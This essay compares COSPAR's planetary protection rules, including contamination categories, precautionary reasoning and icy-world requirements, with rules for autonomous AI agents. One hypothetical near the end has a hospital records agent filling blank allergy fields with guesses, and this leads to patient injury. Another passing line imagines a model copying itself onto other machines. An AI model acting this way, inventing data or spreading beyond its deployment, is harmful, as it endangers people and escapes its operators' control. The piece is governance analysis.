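# Planetary protection as a model for rules on autonomous AI in unknown environments

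## What planetary protection is and why it is compared with AI

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying Earth life to other worlds and from bringing harmful material back. Scientists drew up the first international code for it in 1958, before any spacecraft had reached another world. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the current rules in its Policy on Planetary Protection, and national space agencies apply them to their own missions. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Planetary protection is compared with AI because such an agent, like a spacecraft, may be sent into a place that nobody has studied well and where nobody can easily correct it.

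Contamination can run in two directions. Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world. A Mars lander normally leaves Earth with some living bacteria aboard, because the rules limit their number rather than requiring none. If a few of them reached a warm, damp pocket underground and multiplied, a later mission that drilled there might find cells and be unable to tell whether they were Martian. COSPAR (2026) warns in its current policy that such a "false positive" could keep a returned sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission.

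Backward contamination means bringing possibly harmful extraterrestrial material to Earth or the Moon. In the best-known precaution against it, NASA, the US space agency, quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts, their spacecraft and their samples for 21 days in 1969, while biologists exposed plants, animals and cell cultures to lunar material. Ray recounts in *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* that nobody thought life on the Moon especially likely, but guarding against a small chance of an irreversible change to Earth's biosphere seemed worth the expense. The quarantine was incomplete, because engineers calculated that the air inside the capsule could become dangerously hot unless it vented into the atmosphere at splashdown, and NASA put the crew's safety first. According to Scientific American, NASA repeated the quarantine after Apollo 12 and 14 and dropped it starting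 with Apollo 15, after samples had indicated that the Moon was lifeless.

### Out of reach

Once a spacecraft has left, its operators can do little about what it carries. Mars is roughly 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel one way. An operator who sees something go wrong must wait as long again for a command to arrive. A landing takes about seven minutes, so unless the planets are fairly close, it is over before Earth receives the first signal that it has begun.

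Nobody can swab a spacecraft on the Martian surface, so its bacterial counts come from tests before launch. Landers cannot return to Earth, and switching one off leaves its bacteria in place. Operators can still upload new software and steer a rover away from a doubtful site, but neither step removes organisms that have already reached the soil.

### The treaty, COSPAR and the agencies

The rules have their legal basis in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article IX, states must explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". They must also avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter, and adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. Under Article VI, a state bears "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities, such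 as a company's Mars lander, require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "harmful contamination", as Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues (2023) note in *Planetary protection*, and COSPAR has had to work out what the phrase means in practice.

COSPAR does this without any legal power. It describes the policy as a "voluntary and non-legally binding standard", which spacefaring nations may use as a guide to complying with the treaty. Its Panel on Planetary Protection reviews new science and proposes changes, and COSPAR's governing Bureau validates them. About half of the Panel's members represent authorities such as NASA, the European Space Agency and the Chinese, Indian and Japanese agencies; the other half are independent scientists. COSPAR bars the chair and vice-chairs from representing any authority responsible for treaty compliance.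 The Panel leaves the engineering to whoever flies the mission. The standard becomes binding only where agencies and national regulators write it into their own requirements. In a summary that Cowing (2026) reproduces in *The COSPAR Policy On Planetary Protection*, the Panel describes the guidelines as "globally supported", but the Panel writes those guidelines, and its judgement does not measure compliance.

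The concern is older than the treaty. In 1957, the year of Sputnik, the American biologist Joshua Lederberg and his British colleague J. B. S. Haldane discussed whether the Soviet Union might set off a nuclear weapon on the Moon. According to Ray, they worried that radioactive debris would spoil the surface before anyone could study it. A year later, Lederberg and D. B. Cowie warned in print that researchers were "able to spoil certain possibilities for scientific investigations" long before they could make use of them.

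In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions set up a committee on contamination, adopted the committee's code of conduct and founded COSPAR. The US National Academy of Sciences created its Space Science Board that same year, and the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) says the board played a major part in establishing US policy. The Ranger Moon missions of 1961 were the first to fly under the code. COSPAR set numerical rules for Mars in 1964, three years before the Outer Space Treaty. In 1984 it began sorting missions by target and type, which led to today's five categories.

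The Panel took its present form in 2018. COSPAR revised the whole text in 2024 and approved the current version, with new guidelines for icy worlds, in November 2025 for publication in January 2026. The oldest question, what counts as "harmful contamination", is still open. *What We Could Lose by Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (2026) reports that scientists began discussing how to define the term more clearly for Mars at COSPAR's assembly in Florence in August 2026.

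### Autonomous systems and unknown environments

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one beforehand. *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (Richards, Cernev and colleagues, 2023) describes degrees of autonomy on a scale from "human-in-command", with high intervention, to "human-out-of-the-loop", with none. NASA's Curiosity rover is partway down this scale when its onboard software picks rocks for its instruments to analyse. So is an AI agent that runs commands, edits files and sends messages while its user is busy elsewhere. The rover's operators are too far away to intervene in time, whereas an agent's user could often stop it within seconds but may not read the log until it has taken hundreds of steps.

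An unknown environment is a setting whose dangerous features the operators could not measure or reproduce beforehand. On Mars, the dangerous feature would be a place where Earth microbes can grow. COSPAR assumes that most of the surface is hostile to all known life but allows that such places may exist. For an AI agent, the unknown environment might be a company network it has never encountered, or the live internet, where other agents are also working. Developers can try the agent in a test environment, a closed computer system from which it should not reach outside systems, but this contains only what its builders thought to include. Richards and colleagues describe a similar contrast in engineering between makers of self-driving cars, who can train them in data-rich surroundings on Earth, and designers of exploratory missions, who have few chances to test against the real conditions.

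A spacecraft can contaminate a planet without any onboard intelligence. The microbes it carries act on their own and could keep multiplying long after its computer had failed. Planetary protection rules therefore address uncontrolled consequences, and they would apply in much the same way to a lander that made no decisions of its own.

### The argument from analogy

The reasoning behind planetary protection can be applied to AI in a four-step argument. This argument is a reconstruction, and no published source presents it in this form.

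1. After release, the operator cannot intervene in time to prevent harm.
2. The operator knows the setting poorly and cannot reliably predict what will happen there.
3. Some of the possible harm is irreversible.
4. Therefore the operator must put safeguards in place before release.

All three premises are easy to defend for a Mars lander. Signals to it are delayed and it cannot be recalled, which supports the claim about intervention, and the planet's subsurface is largely unexplored. On irreversibility, Coustenis and colleagues write of "potentially irreparably harming" scientific investigations, and *The Astrobiology Primer* (2006) describes microbes that could cause "irreversible changes" in other worlds' environments.

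AI deployments vary much more. A developer can cut off an agent that runs on the developer's own servers. A model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone may download is much more like the lander, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Ignorance of the setting is also usually partial. The people who run a network know it even if the agent's developer does not, and the developer could ask them, whereas on Mars there is nobody to ask. Only some harms are irreversible. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot make stolen records secret again. The argument is strongest where all three conditions hold, which suggests that duties should become stricter the more fully a deployment meets them. Planetary protection already has graduated duties, set out in its five categories.

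The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that safeguards before release can work. A microbiologist can heat a spacecraft component, culture the microbes that survive and count them. If AI developers have no comparable way to find and reduce the hazard, the same premises support the harsher conclusion that the system should not be released at all. Much of the disagreement over the analogy is likely to be about whether such safeguards can work for AI.

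### Craft, contaminant and target

In the simplest comparison, the spacecraft is the AI agent as its developer deploys it, including the tools, passwords and permissions that let it act. The target is the outside systems the agent reaches and the people who depend on them. The contaminant is anything harmful the agent leaves there, such as faulty code, leaked data or a new security hole. Backward contamination would be a developer bringing code or data that the agent produced or gathered outside into the developer's own systems without checking it.

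The contaminant is the weakest part of the analogy. A spore is separate from the spacecraft, so engineers can kill it without giving up any part of the mission. An agent's capacity for damage is often the same capacity that makes it useful, since a system that can find and repair a security flaw can generally exploit one. No equivalent of heat treatment removes only the harmful part. If a model copied itself onto other machines, the model would become the contaminant and the product that carried it would become the spacecraft.

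### What earlier analogies for AI teach

Almost nobody has published a comparison between planetary protection and AI governance. The closest is a short article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which compares each new AI model to a spaceship. Under its "Space Exploration Approach", developers would register frontier models before or during training, report regularly on newly discovered capabilities, and submit to independent audits when a capability met set risk criteria. The article draws on the reporting practices of space missions but not their contamination rules. It emphasizes learning after launch, whereas planetary protection imposes most of its requirements before launch.

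Other writers have borrowed from space law without reaching planetary protection. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, takes the Outer Space Treaty as proof that rival powers can agree on an uncertain technology, and concedes that its drafters did not foresee private space companies. The Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025) proposes the state responsibility of Article VI as a model for cyberspace. Traffic also runs the other way: *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* applies lessons from risk analysis on Earth to space activities, contamination among them. Planetary protection even has borrowed pictures of its own, which Likavčan (2025) examines in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*

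Research on analogies gives reasons to treat this comparison with care. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "the new electricity". None is a spacecraft or a contamination rule. Maas warns that several analogies are always available for a new technology, that each favours different regulation, and that any of them may miss a key trait of the technology or suggest one it lacks. Analogies also affect opinion, but only to a limited extent. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health remedies than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

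Vermeer (2024) offers a more usable procedure in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He chose four technologies because influential people were already proposing their governance as a model for AI, and because the technologies differ from one another. He then compared them on traits that affect how well governance works.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Both civil and military uses | High barriers to developing it | Physical assets that can be controlled |
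|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that no single model fits all AI and that the useful one depends on which traits a given kind of AI turns out to have. Judged by the same traits, planetary protection would resemble nuclear technology. Few organisations can build an interplanetary craft, and each craft is a physical object that leaves from a known launch site, where an official can withhold permission. A trained model, by contrast, is a file, and Vermeer cautions policymakers against any mechanism that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. This is a problem for AI rules that would use a checkpoint like launch approval.

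COSPAR's origins have more in common with genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and in 1975 about 140 participants met at Asilomar, California, to agree on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer attributes that success to a fairly small community with shared norms and a narrow, technical agenda. The scientists who founded planetary protection were in a similar position, raising an alarm about their own field before anyone had a commercial stake in Mars. AI developers were not in that position in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models. Vermeer notes that the field promptly ignored the call, including many of the people who had signed it.

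## What the rules protect, and the case for precaution

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid only "harmful" contamination, which suggests that some contamination is tolerable. The treaty does not define "harmful", so a space agency needs a test of harm before it can say whether a lander carrying living bacteria complies. COSPAR's test reflects the founders' wish to protect future research.

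### Harm to an investigation

COSPAR's policy has two objectives. Missions must not compromise the scientific study of how life and its chemical precursors arose and developed, and they must not endanger Earth with the material they bring back. COSPAR's list of defined terms does not include "harmful contamination", but COSPAR comes close to defining it in a stated assumption, where it prefers to limit the chance of contamination "when that contamination could be harmful for understanding" the origin of life. So on other worlds, the policy is concerned with harm to knowledge. Harris (2023), in *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier*, likewise calls the concern "primarily scientific" and contrasts it with ethical and conservation concerns.

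This reading leaves much unprotected. Jupiter's moon Io is of so little interest for the origin of life that COSPAR sets no limit on the microbes a lander may carry there. COSPAR also states that the policy does not protect celestial bodies "for their own sake". Even its protection of the Moon from Martian material is meant to keep travel between Earth and the Moon unrestricted.

The reading also covers some nonliving material. Glue or fuel residue could be mistaken for a trace of ancient chemistry, so COSPAR asks many missions to list the organic materials they carry. Later investigators can use the list to check whether a puzzling compound came from a spacecraft, even though the residue stays on the planet.

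COSPAR's threshold for failure with living contaminants is a "biological inoculation event", which it defines as the introduction of a living organism into a place on another world where the organism could replicate. A place qualifies if it is warmer than −28°C and has a water activity above 0.5. Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a material divided by that of pure water, so pure water has a value of 1. Honey, in which few microbes can grow, has a value of about 0.6. COSPAR set both limits slightly beyond the most extreme conditions in which biologists have reported growth.

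An inoculation event occurs when even one living organism reaches a habitable place, whether or not it multiplies. If a lander leaves a bacterium on a dry plain at −60°C, that is contamination but not an inoculation event. The event occurs if wind then carries the living cell into a cave with damp salt at −20°C. Scientists lose something only if the cell's descendants later turn up in a sample or crowd out whatever was there before. That loss depends on missions that nobody has planned yet, but engineers can at least estimate the chance of an inoculation event, which makes the event a more practical target for a rule.

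### Why protection has an end date

COSPAR protects the evidence on another world for a limited time, called the period of biological exploration. During this period, preserving the world's native state is a leading concern, so that scientists can carry out an "initial biological exploration". For Mars the period is 50 years from a spacecraft's launch, although in its guidance on probability calculations COSPAR instead counts at least 50 years from arrival. For icy worlds, such as Jupiter's moon Europa, it is 1,000 years from the beginning of the 21st century. COSPAR attributes the difference between Mars and icy worlds to the expected frequency of missions. Spacecraft visit Mars often, so scientists should be able to complete a first search there much sooner.

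An end date makes sense if the aim is to let scientists look first, because strict cleanliness matters less once they have done so. It also matters because the risk accumulates over time. If contamination has a constant chance *p* of happening each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the total is about 0.05% after 50 years, 1% after 1,000 years and more than 99.99% after a million. Real microbes die off, so the formula exaggerates the distant risk, but a limit on the total chance of contamination still means little without a stated period.

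COSPAR cites calculations for the European JUICE mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede, which found that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for Earth life. That is far longer than the 1,000-year period, so the mission qualified for less strict requirements. If the rules were meant to protect Ganymede for its own sake, the delay would not be a reason to relax them, because it would only postpone the harm.

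The dates are forecasts about research programmes and could be wrong. If governments lose interest in Mars, the search may have barely begun after 50 years. COSPAR sets no comparable date for protecting Earth, whose inhabitants will still need its biosphere however much they learn about it.

### Whether other worlds deserve protection for their own sake

Some scientists and philosophers surveyed by Likavčan consider this purpose too narrow. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed "planetary parks", modelled on wilderness reserves, partly for science and partly because they think such places have value apart from any human use. Woodruff Sullivan went further and proposed a general rule: "Cause neither physical nor biological harm to any planetary body and its ecosystems." Others would protect unusual rock formations as well as possible life.

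The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same accident. In 2019 the private Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dormant tardigrades, which are microscopic animals. The crash probably did little harm by COSPAR's standard, since the animals cannot multiply on the lunar surface and few scientists expect to find life there. It was still wrong under Sullivan's rule, regardless of what scientists lost.

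Likavčan thinks it is a mistake to picture the solar system as an untouched wilderness. Planets exchange material without human help. A meteorite that researchers found in Antarctica in 1984, for example, came from Mars. Samples from the asteroid Bennu contained 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses, which fits the idea that comets and asteroids supplied some of the ingredients of life. Likavčan prefers to see the solar system as a construction site, with human activity as one of the processes at work in it. He points out that people construct even nature reserves on Earth, through laws and enforcement.

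Meteorites do carry material between planets, but this does not show that contamination by spacecraft is harmless. A probe can deliver fresh bacteria to a site its operators chose because it might harbor life, which is very different from a rock drifting through space for a million years. Past exchange may even strengthen the scientific case for keeping spacecraft clean, because if Martian organisms share an ancestor with Earth's, researchers will find it harder to tell a native microbe from one that arrived on a probe.

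Likavčan accepts the scientific reason for controlling contamination and wants agencies to weigh the risks and benefits of each mission. His criticism therefore applies to Sullivan far more than to COSPAR. Their positions would differ in practice if someone proposed to introduce life deliberately. Likavčan quotes the NASA scientist Christopher McKay, who suggests that astrobiology should aim to "enhance the richness and diversity of life in the Universe". Sullivan's rule would permanently prohibit planting a garden in Martian soil, whereas COSPAR's first objective gives no reason to prohibit it once scientists have finished their search.

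### Weak and strong precaution

Nobody has shown that a particular spacecraft would damage any of the interests the rules protect. Planetary protection therefore relies on some version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should sometimes act against a possible harm before they have proof of it.

In 1992, governments agreed to a weak version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not require them to stop the activity that poses the threat, or to take measures regardless of cost.

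The United Nations' *World Charter for Nature* (1982) contains a much stronger version. Its rule for activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature is that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Another strong version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin. Their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity "rather than the public".

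COSPAR's rules combine elements of the World Charter and Wingspread. They let landers take living bacteria to Mars even though nobody fully understands what the bacteria might do there, which the World Charter's wording seems to rule out. Their burden of proof is closer to Wingspread's. COSPAR recommends that whoever flies a mission give the authorising body "a reasoned argument" that the mission will meet the objectives. It also presumes that an icy world needs the stricter controls until a mission team shows otherwise.

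### The argument for precaution

The case for cleaning a spacecraft before launch has four premises. The wording here is a reconstruction from COSPAR's objectives and assumptions.

1. Another world may hold life, or evidence of how life begins.
2. Earth organisms that reached a habitable part of that world could spread, and nobody could remove them.
3. Their presence could destroy or confuse evidence that scientists cannot get elsewhere.
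4. Operators can greatly reduce the chance of this at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore operators should take these measures without waiting for proof that harm would otherwise follow.

The first premise is only that something is possible, but the possibility has to be serious. According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that a threat must be realistic before it justifies precaution. Mars meets that standard. Harris describes a 2022 study of *Deinococcus radiodurans*, an unusually hardy bacterium from Earth. By drying and freezing it, researchers raised the radiation dose it could survive from 25 to 140 kilograys, and they estimated that it might last 280 million years if buried ten metres deep on Mars. The result makes long survival underground more plausible, though it is not evidence that Martian life exists.

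The second premise is more doubtful. COSPAR itself calls the chance of Earth microbes multiplying on another world "extremely low". According to Harris, a 2021 National Academies report found that microbes on the Martian surface, or in isolated pockets just below it, were unlikely to compromise later research. The report also accepted that wind or a robot might carry living cells to caves or deep aquifers, where they could grow. The premise is therefore fairly strong for a drill that might reach such places and weak for a rover on an ordinary plain. Cells that stay dormant where they land can't be retrieved either, but they contaminate only that spot.

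Contamination that would "destroy or confuse" evidence could cause anything from a minor delay to a permanent loss, depending on how far the microbes spread. Investigators could use genetic sequencing to identify a familiar cleanroom bacterium in a Martian sample and then discount it. An unfamiliar species would be harder to discount, and if Earth microbes had displaced a native population, sequencing could not recover it.

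Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the mission. Engineers have cleaned robotic landers since NASA's Viking missions of the 1970s, although critics dispute whether the benefit justifies the expense. Astronauts, however, cannot be sterilised. COSPAR concedes that they will not be able to do everything on Mars inside closed systems, and recommends that robots examine any uncharacterised site before a crew enters it. McKay adds that human explorers may be needed to settle whether Mars has life. If so, requiring sterile exploration could prevent the discovery it was meant to protect.

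The argument is a good case for cleaning robotic spacecraft, especially those that might reach warm, wet places underground. It does not show that every lander must be sterile, and it needs a different fourth premise to cover crewed missions.

### When to plan for the worst case

The argument changes when a spacecraft returns to Earth, because it could damage Earth's biosphere. Most scientists consider this very unlikely, but it would be much worse than a spoiled experiment. Some philosophers would handle such cases with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

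Maximin can lead to silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how events turn out, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. But if the better outcome has a 99% chance for each option, the first is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9, so hardly anyone would choose the first.

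The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases in which people cannot estimate the probabilities reliably, they care little about gains beyond the safe minimum, the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic.

Opening a Martian sample in an ordinary laboratory meets most of these conditions. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, an ecological disaster would be unacceptable, and scientists would gain little by skipping containment because they can study the sample inside a sealed facility. People can still disagree about whether the threat is realistic. A one-way lander fits the conditions less well. The surest way to avoid the worst case would be never to land, but scientists would then lose knowledge they value highly. COSPAR instead limits the chance of contamination, which lets the mission go ahead.

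### Objections to precaution

In the best-known attack on the strong precautionary principle, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it gives no guidance because it prohibits every option, including inaction (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). A regulator who bans a drug because it is unproven exposes patients to the disease it might have treated. Sunstein thinks the principle looks usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, for example, and tend to forget how improbable an imagined disaster is.

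Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle shifts the burden of proof without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. Under it, a company has to investigate the dangers of its product before selling it, and may sell it if the evidence is good enough. This is a fair defence of Wingspread, but a weaker one of the World Charter's instruction not to proceed until people fully understand the effects, because people seldom understand them fully.

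Sunstein's objection is also weaker in space than on Earth, because a space agency can usually be cautious about contamination without creating another danger to health or the environment. Postponing a robotic mission to Europa costs money and delays research, but it doesn't leave patients untreated.

Strict rules might delay settlements on other planets, which some people regard as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, or mining that could make people richer. NASA faced a more immediate conflict with Apollo 11, when it had to choose between a complete quarantine and the safety of the crew. It is sensible to weigh these drawbacks, but also to consider that delay is easier to reverse than contamination. A government that keeps a Martian cave clean for 20 years can still decide to open it, but it cannot undo contamination. This is a good reason to wait when delay does little harm, but a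 poor one when people are in danger now.

Harris thinks the regime is already moving from precaution towards cost-benefit analysis, and approves. She argues that precaution is easy to understand and apply while damage is theoretical. She would compare costs with benefits once people can cause damage and have strong economic, social and cultural reasons to explore. She wants Congress to make one US agency responsible for reviewing government and private missions, modelled on federal agencies' existing environmental reviews. This would loosen some requirements but extend the rules to companies they don't currently cover.

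Cost-benefit analysis, though, needs some important numbers that nobody has, such as the probability that Mars has life and the value of the first uncontaminated evidence of it. Hopster defends precaution as a rule for situations in which cost-benefit analysis fails to give an answer. An agency could use both methods, with cost-benefit analysis for a rover on a well-studied plain and a precautionary rule for a drill entering unknown groundwater. Harris's environmental review is itself partly precautionary, because it requires an agency to look for harm before it acts.

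### What an AI agent could damage

COSPAR could begin with a short list of interests because Mars has no known inhabitants. An AI agent nearly always enters a place where people already have something to lose, and those people may disagree about which loss matters most. The table applies COSPAR's approach to three such places, and its entries are inferences from the analogy.

| Setting | Interests to protect | Harm that people can usually undo | Harm that they cannot undo |
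|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patients' health and privacy; accurate records | A wrong entry that nobody has acted on | Injury from a wrong treatment; exposure of a diagnosis |
| Market | Savings; prices that reflect real offers | A mistaken trade that the exchange cancels | Bankruptcy of a firm that relied on a false price |
| Computer network | Working services; secret data; trustworthy logs | Deletion of a file that has a backup | Publication of private data; loss of the only record of an intrusion |

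In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital lets an agent tidy its patient records. The agent finds thousands of blank allergy fields and enters "no known allergies" where nothing in the file mentions an allergy. Most of these entries are correct. But a blank field used to prompt a nurse to ask the patient, and now the nurse sees an answer and doesn't ask. Pharmacies and other clinics copy the entries overnight. Some weeks later, a doctor gives penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

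The agent has harmed a patient and also damaged evidence. Staff could correctly infer from the blank field that nobody had checked. Once the agent has filled it in, they cannot tell whether the entry is a guess or something a patient reported. In COSPAR's terms, the false entry is contamination, and its arrival in a field that other systems copy is close to an inoculation event. The hospital can correct its own database within an hour, but it may never find all the copies, and it cannot undo the allergic reaction.

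Under the four premises, the case for precaution is stronger here than for many Mars landers. The interest being protected certainly exists, the errors spread by a known route, and the safeguards require little effort. The hospital could mark every entry the agent makes, much as COSPAR asks missions to list their organic materials. It could also stop other systems from copying an entry until a staff member has confirmed it.

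Keeping the agent out altogether would be harder to justify. Human staff also leave fields blank and make mistakes, so refusing the agent has risks for patients, as Sunstein would predict. It also fails at least one of Gardiner's conditions, because the hospital cares a great deal about the benefits it would give up. The Rio version fits better, and under it the hospital should adopt the cheap safeguards now, without waiting for proof that the agent will injure someone.

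The idea behind the period of biological exploration applies here too. A hospital that lets the agent edit every record on the first day loses its only clean comparison. If it keeps the agent out of some wards for six months, it can measure whether the agent reduces errors. It can then lift the restriction and decide whether to use the agent in those wards.

Some proposals for AI policy are closer to strong precaution. In its 2023 call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. It also wanted shared safety protocols to make such systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. COSPAR demands much less of a Mars lander. It can tolerate a small risk of contamination because it has decided which interest its limits protect. The developer of a general-purpose model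 cannot know in advance every interest the model might affect, but a hospital can at least name its own interests and say what evidence would satisfy it.

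## How a mission is assigned a contamination category

COSPAR sorts missions into five categories according to the body a spacecraft visits and whether it flies past, orbits, lands or brings something home. The category determines what the mission must do, from a little paperwork to sterilising hardware. The table condenses COSPAR's current lists. An organic inventory is a record of the carbon-based materials aboard, and a cleanroom is an assembly hall with filtered air.

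| Category | Target | Mission type | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Mercury, Io, some heat-altered asteroids | Any one-way mission | No cleaning; keep stray hardware away from Mars |
| II | Venus, giant planets, comets, carbon-rich asteroids; icy worlds if the team shows a very low risk | Any one-way mission | Short plan and reports; organic inventory; cleanroom for the outer planets and their moons |
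| II (Moon) | Moon | Flyby, orbiter | Short plan and reports |
| IIa | Moon, away from the poles and permanent shadow | Lander | Also a list of volatile organics, leftover propellant and exhaust products |
| IIb | Lunar poles and permanently shadowed areas | Lander | Also a complete organic inventory |
| III | Mars; icy worlds by default | Flyby, orbiter | Cleanroom; organic inventory; limit on the risk of accidental impact or contamination |
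| IV | Icy worlds by default | Lander | Microbe counts; contamination analysis; cleaning as needed |
| IVa | Mars | Lander that does not look for living organisms | Limits on spores; organic inventory |
| IVb | Mars | Lander that looks for living organisms or collects samples for return | As IVa, with a far stricter spore limit for the lander or its sampling equipment |
| IVc | Special regions of Mars | Lander or rover that enters one | As IVa, with a far stricter spore limit for the lander or the parts that touch the region |
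| V, unrestricted | Venus, the Moon, other bodies that scientists judge lifeless | Earth return | Duties of the outbound trip only |
| V, restricted | Mars; other bodies that might hold life | Earth return | Outbound duties, plus containment |

Category V applies in addition to the outbound category. A mission that collects Martian soil must therefore meet the IVb rules on the way out and the restricted Earth return rules on the way home.

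The line between Category II and the stricter categories depends on whether scientists consider the chance of contamination "remote" or "significant". COSPAR calls the chance remote if the target has no place where Earth organisms could multiply, or if they are very unlikely to reach one. It calls the chance significant if such a place exists and there is a plausible way for them to reach it. For example, a chemist might want to study both Jupiter's atmosphere and a Martian cave, but Earth bacteria might be able to grow only in the cave.

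### One spacecraft, several categories

Each combination of mission and target gets a category, so one spacecraft can have more than one. According to the European Space Agency's summary *Juice*, the JUICE mission is in Category III for Europa and Category II for Ganymede. The craft is due to fly past Europa twice and later orbit Ganymede for ten months. In *JUICE Mission Overview and Planetary Protection Approach*, Erd (2023) reports that engineers had to keep the chance of an accidental collision with Europa below 1 in 10,000, and calculated it to be about 1 in 13,500. For Ganymede, they only had to document the microbes aboard.

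A planet that a craft uses only to change course can also affect the mission's category. Under NASA's *NID 8020.109A*, a directive since replaced, a mission that swung past one planet on its way to another typically followed the rules for whichever planet needed more protection.

Even a lander's instruments can change its category. If two landers bound for the same Martian plain were identical except that one carried an instrument for detecting living organisms, that one would be in IVb and the other in IVa. The categories differ because a few dead cells from Earth would do the planet little harm but could ruin the experiment.

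### Why categories replaced a universal calculation

Before 1984, NASA required almost every planetary mission to calculate its probability of contaminating its target. The combined probability for all missions to a planet of biological interest could not exceed 1 in 1,000 during the period of biological exploration, and each mission received a share of that limit. NASA sorted missions into classes mostly by type, with flybys in one class and all landers in another. Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981), in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, judged the requirements excessive for a craft such as Voyager, which only flew past its targets. They also complained that each new project had to negotiate its own figures and often asked for waivers.

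The calculation depended above all on the probability of growth, the chance that an Earth microbe would multiply after it arrived. Nobody could measure this probability, but in 1978 a committee of the US Space Science Board reluctantly supplied upper limits for Mars, ranging from 1 in 10 billion near the surface to 1 in 10 million at the polar caps. The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, published in 1992, describes these values as subjective.

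For the outer planets, the committee proposed a value below 1 in 100 trillion. Barengoltz and colleagues explain that the value served only to satisfy NASA's commitment to a mathematical demonstration. With a number that small, even a spacecraft carrying 100 times the usual load of microbes would have passed. The committee itself condemned assigning probabilities to "phenomena that are qualitatively unknown".

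Barengoltz and colleagues proposed that scientists openly state their judgement of how much a planet mattered to biology and how badly a given type of mission might contaminate it. Those judgements would directly determine the mission's requirements. In 1984 NASA took a scheme of this kind to COSPAR, which accepted it. The missions that caused most concern, chiefly Mars landings and returns to Earth, still needed calculations.

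Categories were easier to apply than the old formula, but their reliability depended on the science behind them. The 1981 proposal listed every moon of the outer planets as having minimal biological interest and placed the Galileo mission to Jupiter in Category II, with no mandatory contamination control. Galileo then found strong evidence of an ocean beneath Europa's ice. According to *Review of Exchange Processes on Ganymede in View of Its Planetary Protection*, by Grasset, Bunce and colleagues, controllers sent the craft into Jupiter's atmosphere so that it could not contaminate the moons.

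### Icy worlds: strict unless shown otherwise

COSPAR's 2026 rule for icy worlds makes a mistake like this less likely. Previously, only Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus went straight into Categories III and IV. Callisto, another moon of Jupiter, was in Category II. Ganymede, Titan and a few others had a provisional label, II*, until somebody analysed the risk. COSPAR has now dropped that label, which many people found unclear, and reversed the starting point. A mission team works through four steps:

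1. **Check the definition.** An icy world has an outer shell made mostly of water ice and enough mass to be nearly round. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected examples. They include the dwarf planet Ceres, as a cautious choice, although parts of its surface may not be mostly ice.
2. **Start with the strict category.** A flyby or orbiter begins in Category III and a lander in Category IV.
3. **Calculate the chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28°C within the 1,000-year period.** The team must include other moons the craft might hit, assume the worst angle and speed of impact, and estimate how quickly material could travel down through the ice.
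4. **Compare the result with 1 in 10,000.** If the chance is lower, the mission can move to Category II. Otherwise it stays where it is, and the team must show that the chance of delivering a *living organism* to such a place is below 1 in 10,000.

Doran et al., whose 2026 paper set out the change, describe this as a two-stage probability calculation. The stages are related by a simple product:

P(living organism arrives) = P(hardware arrives) × P(a living organism is on it, given that it arrives)

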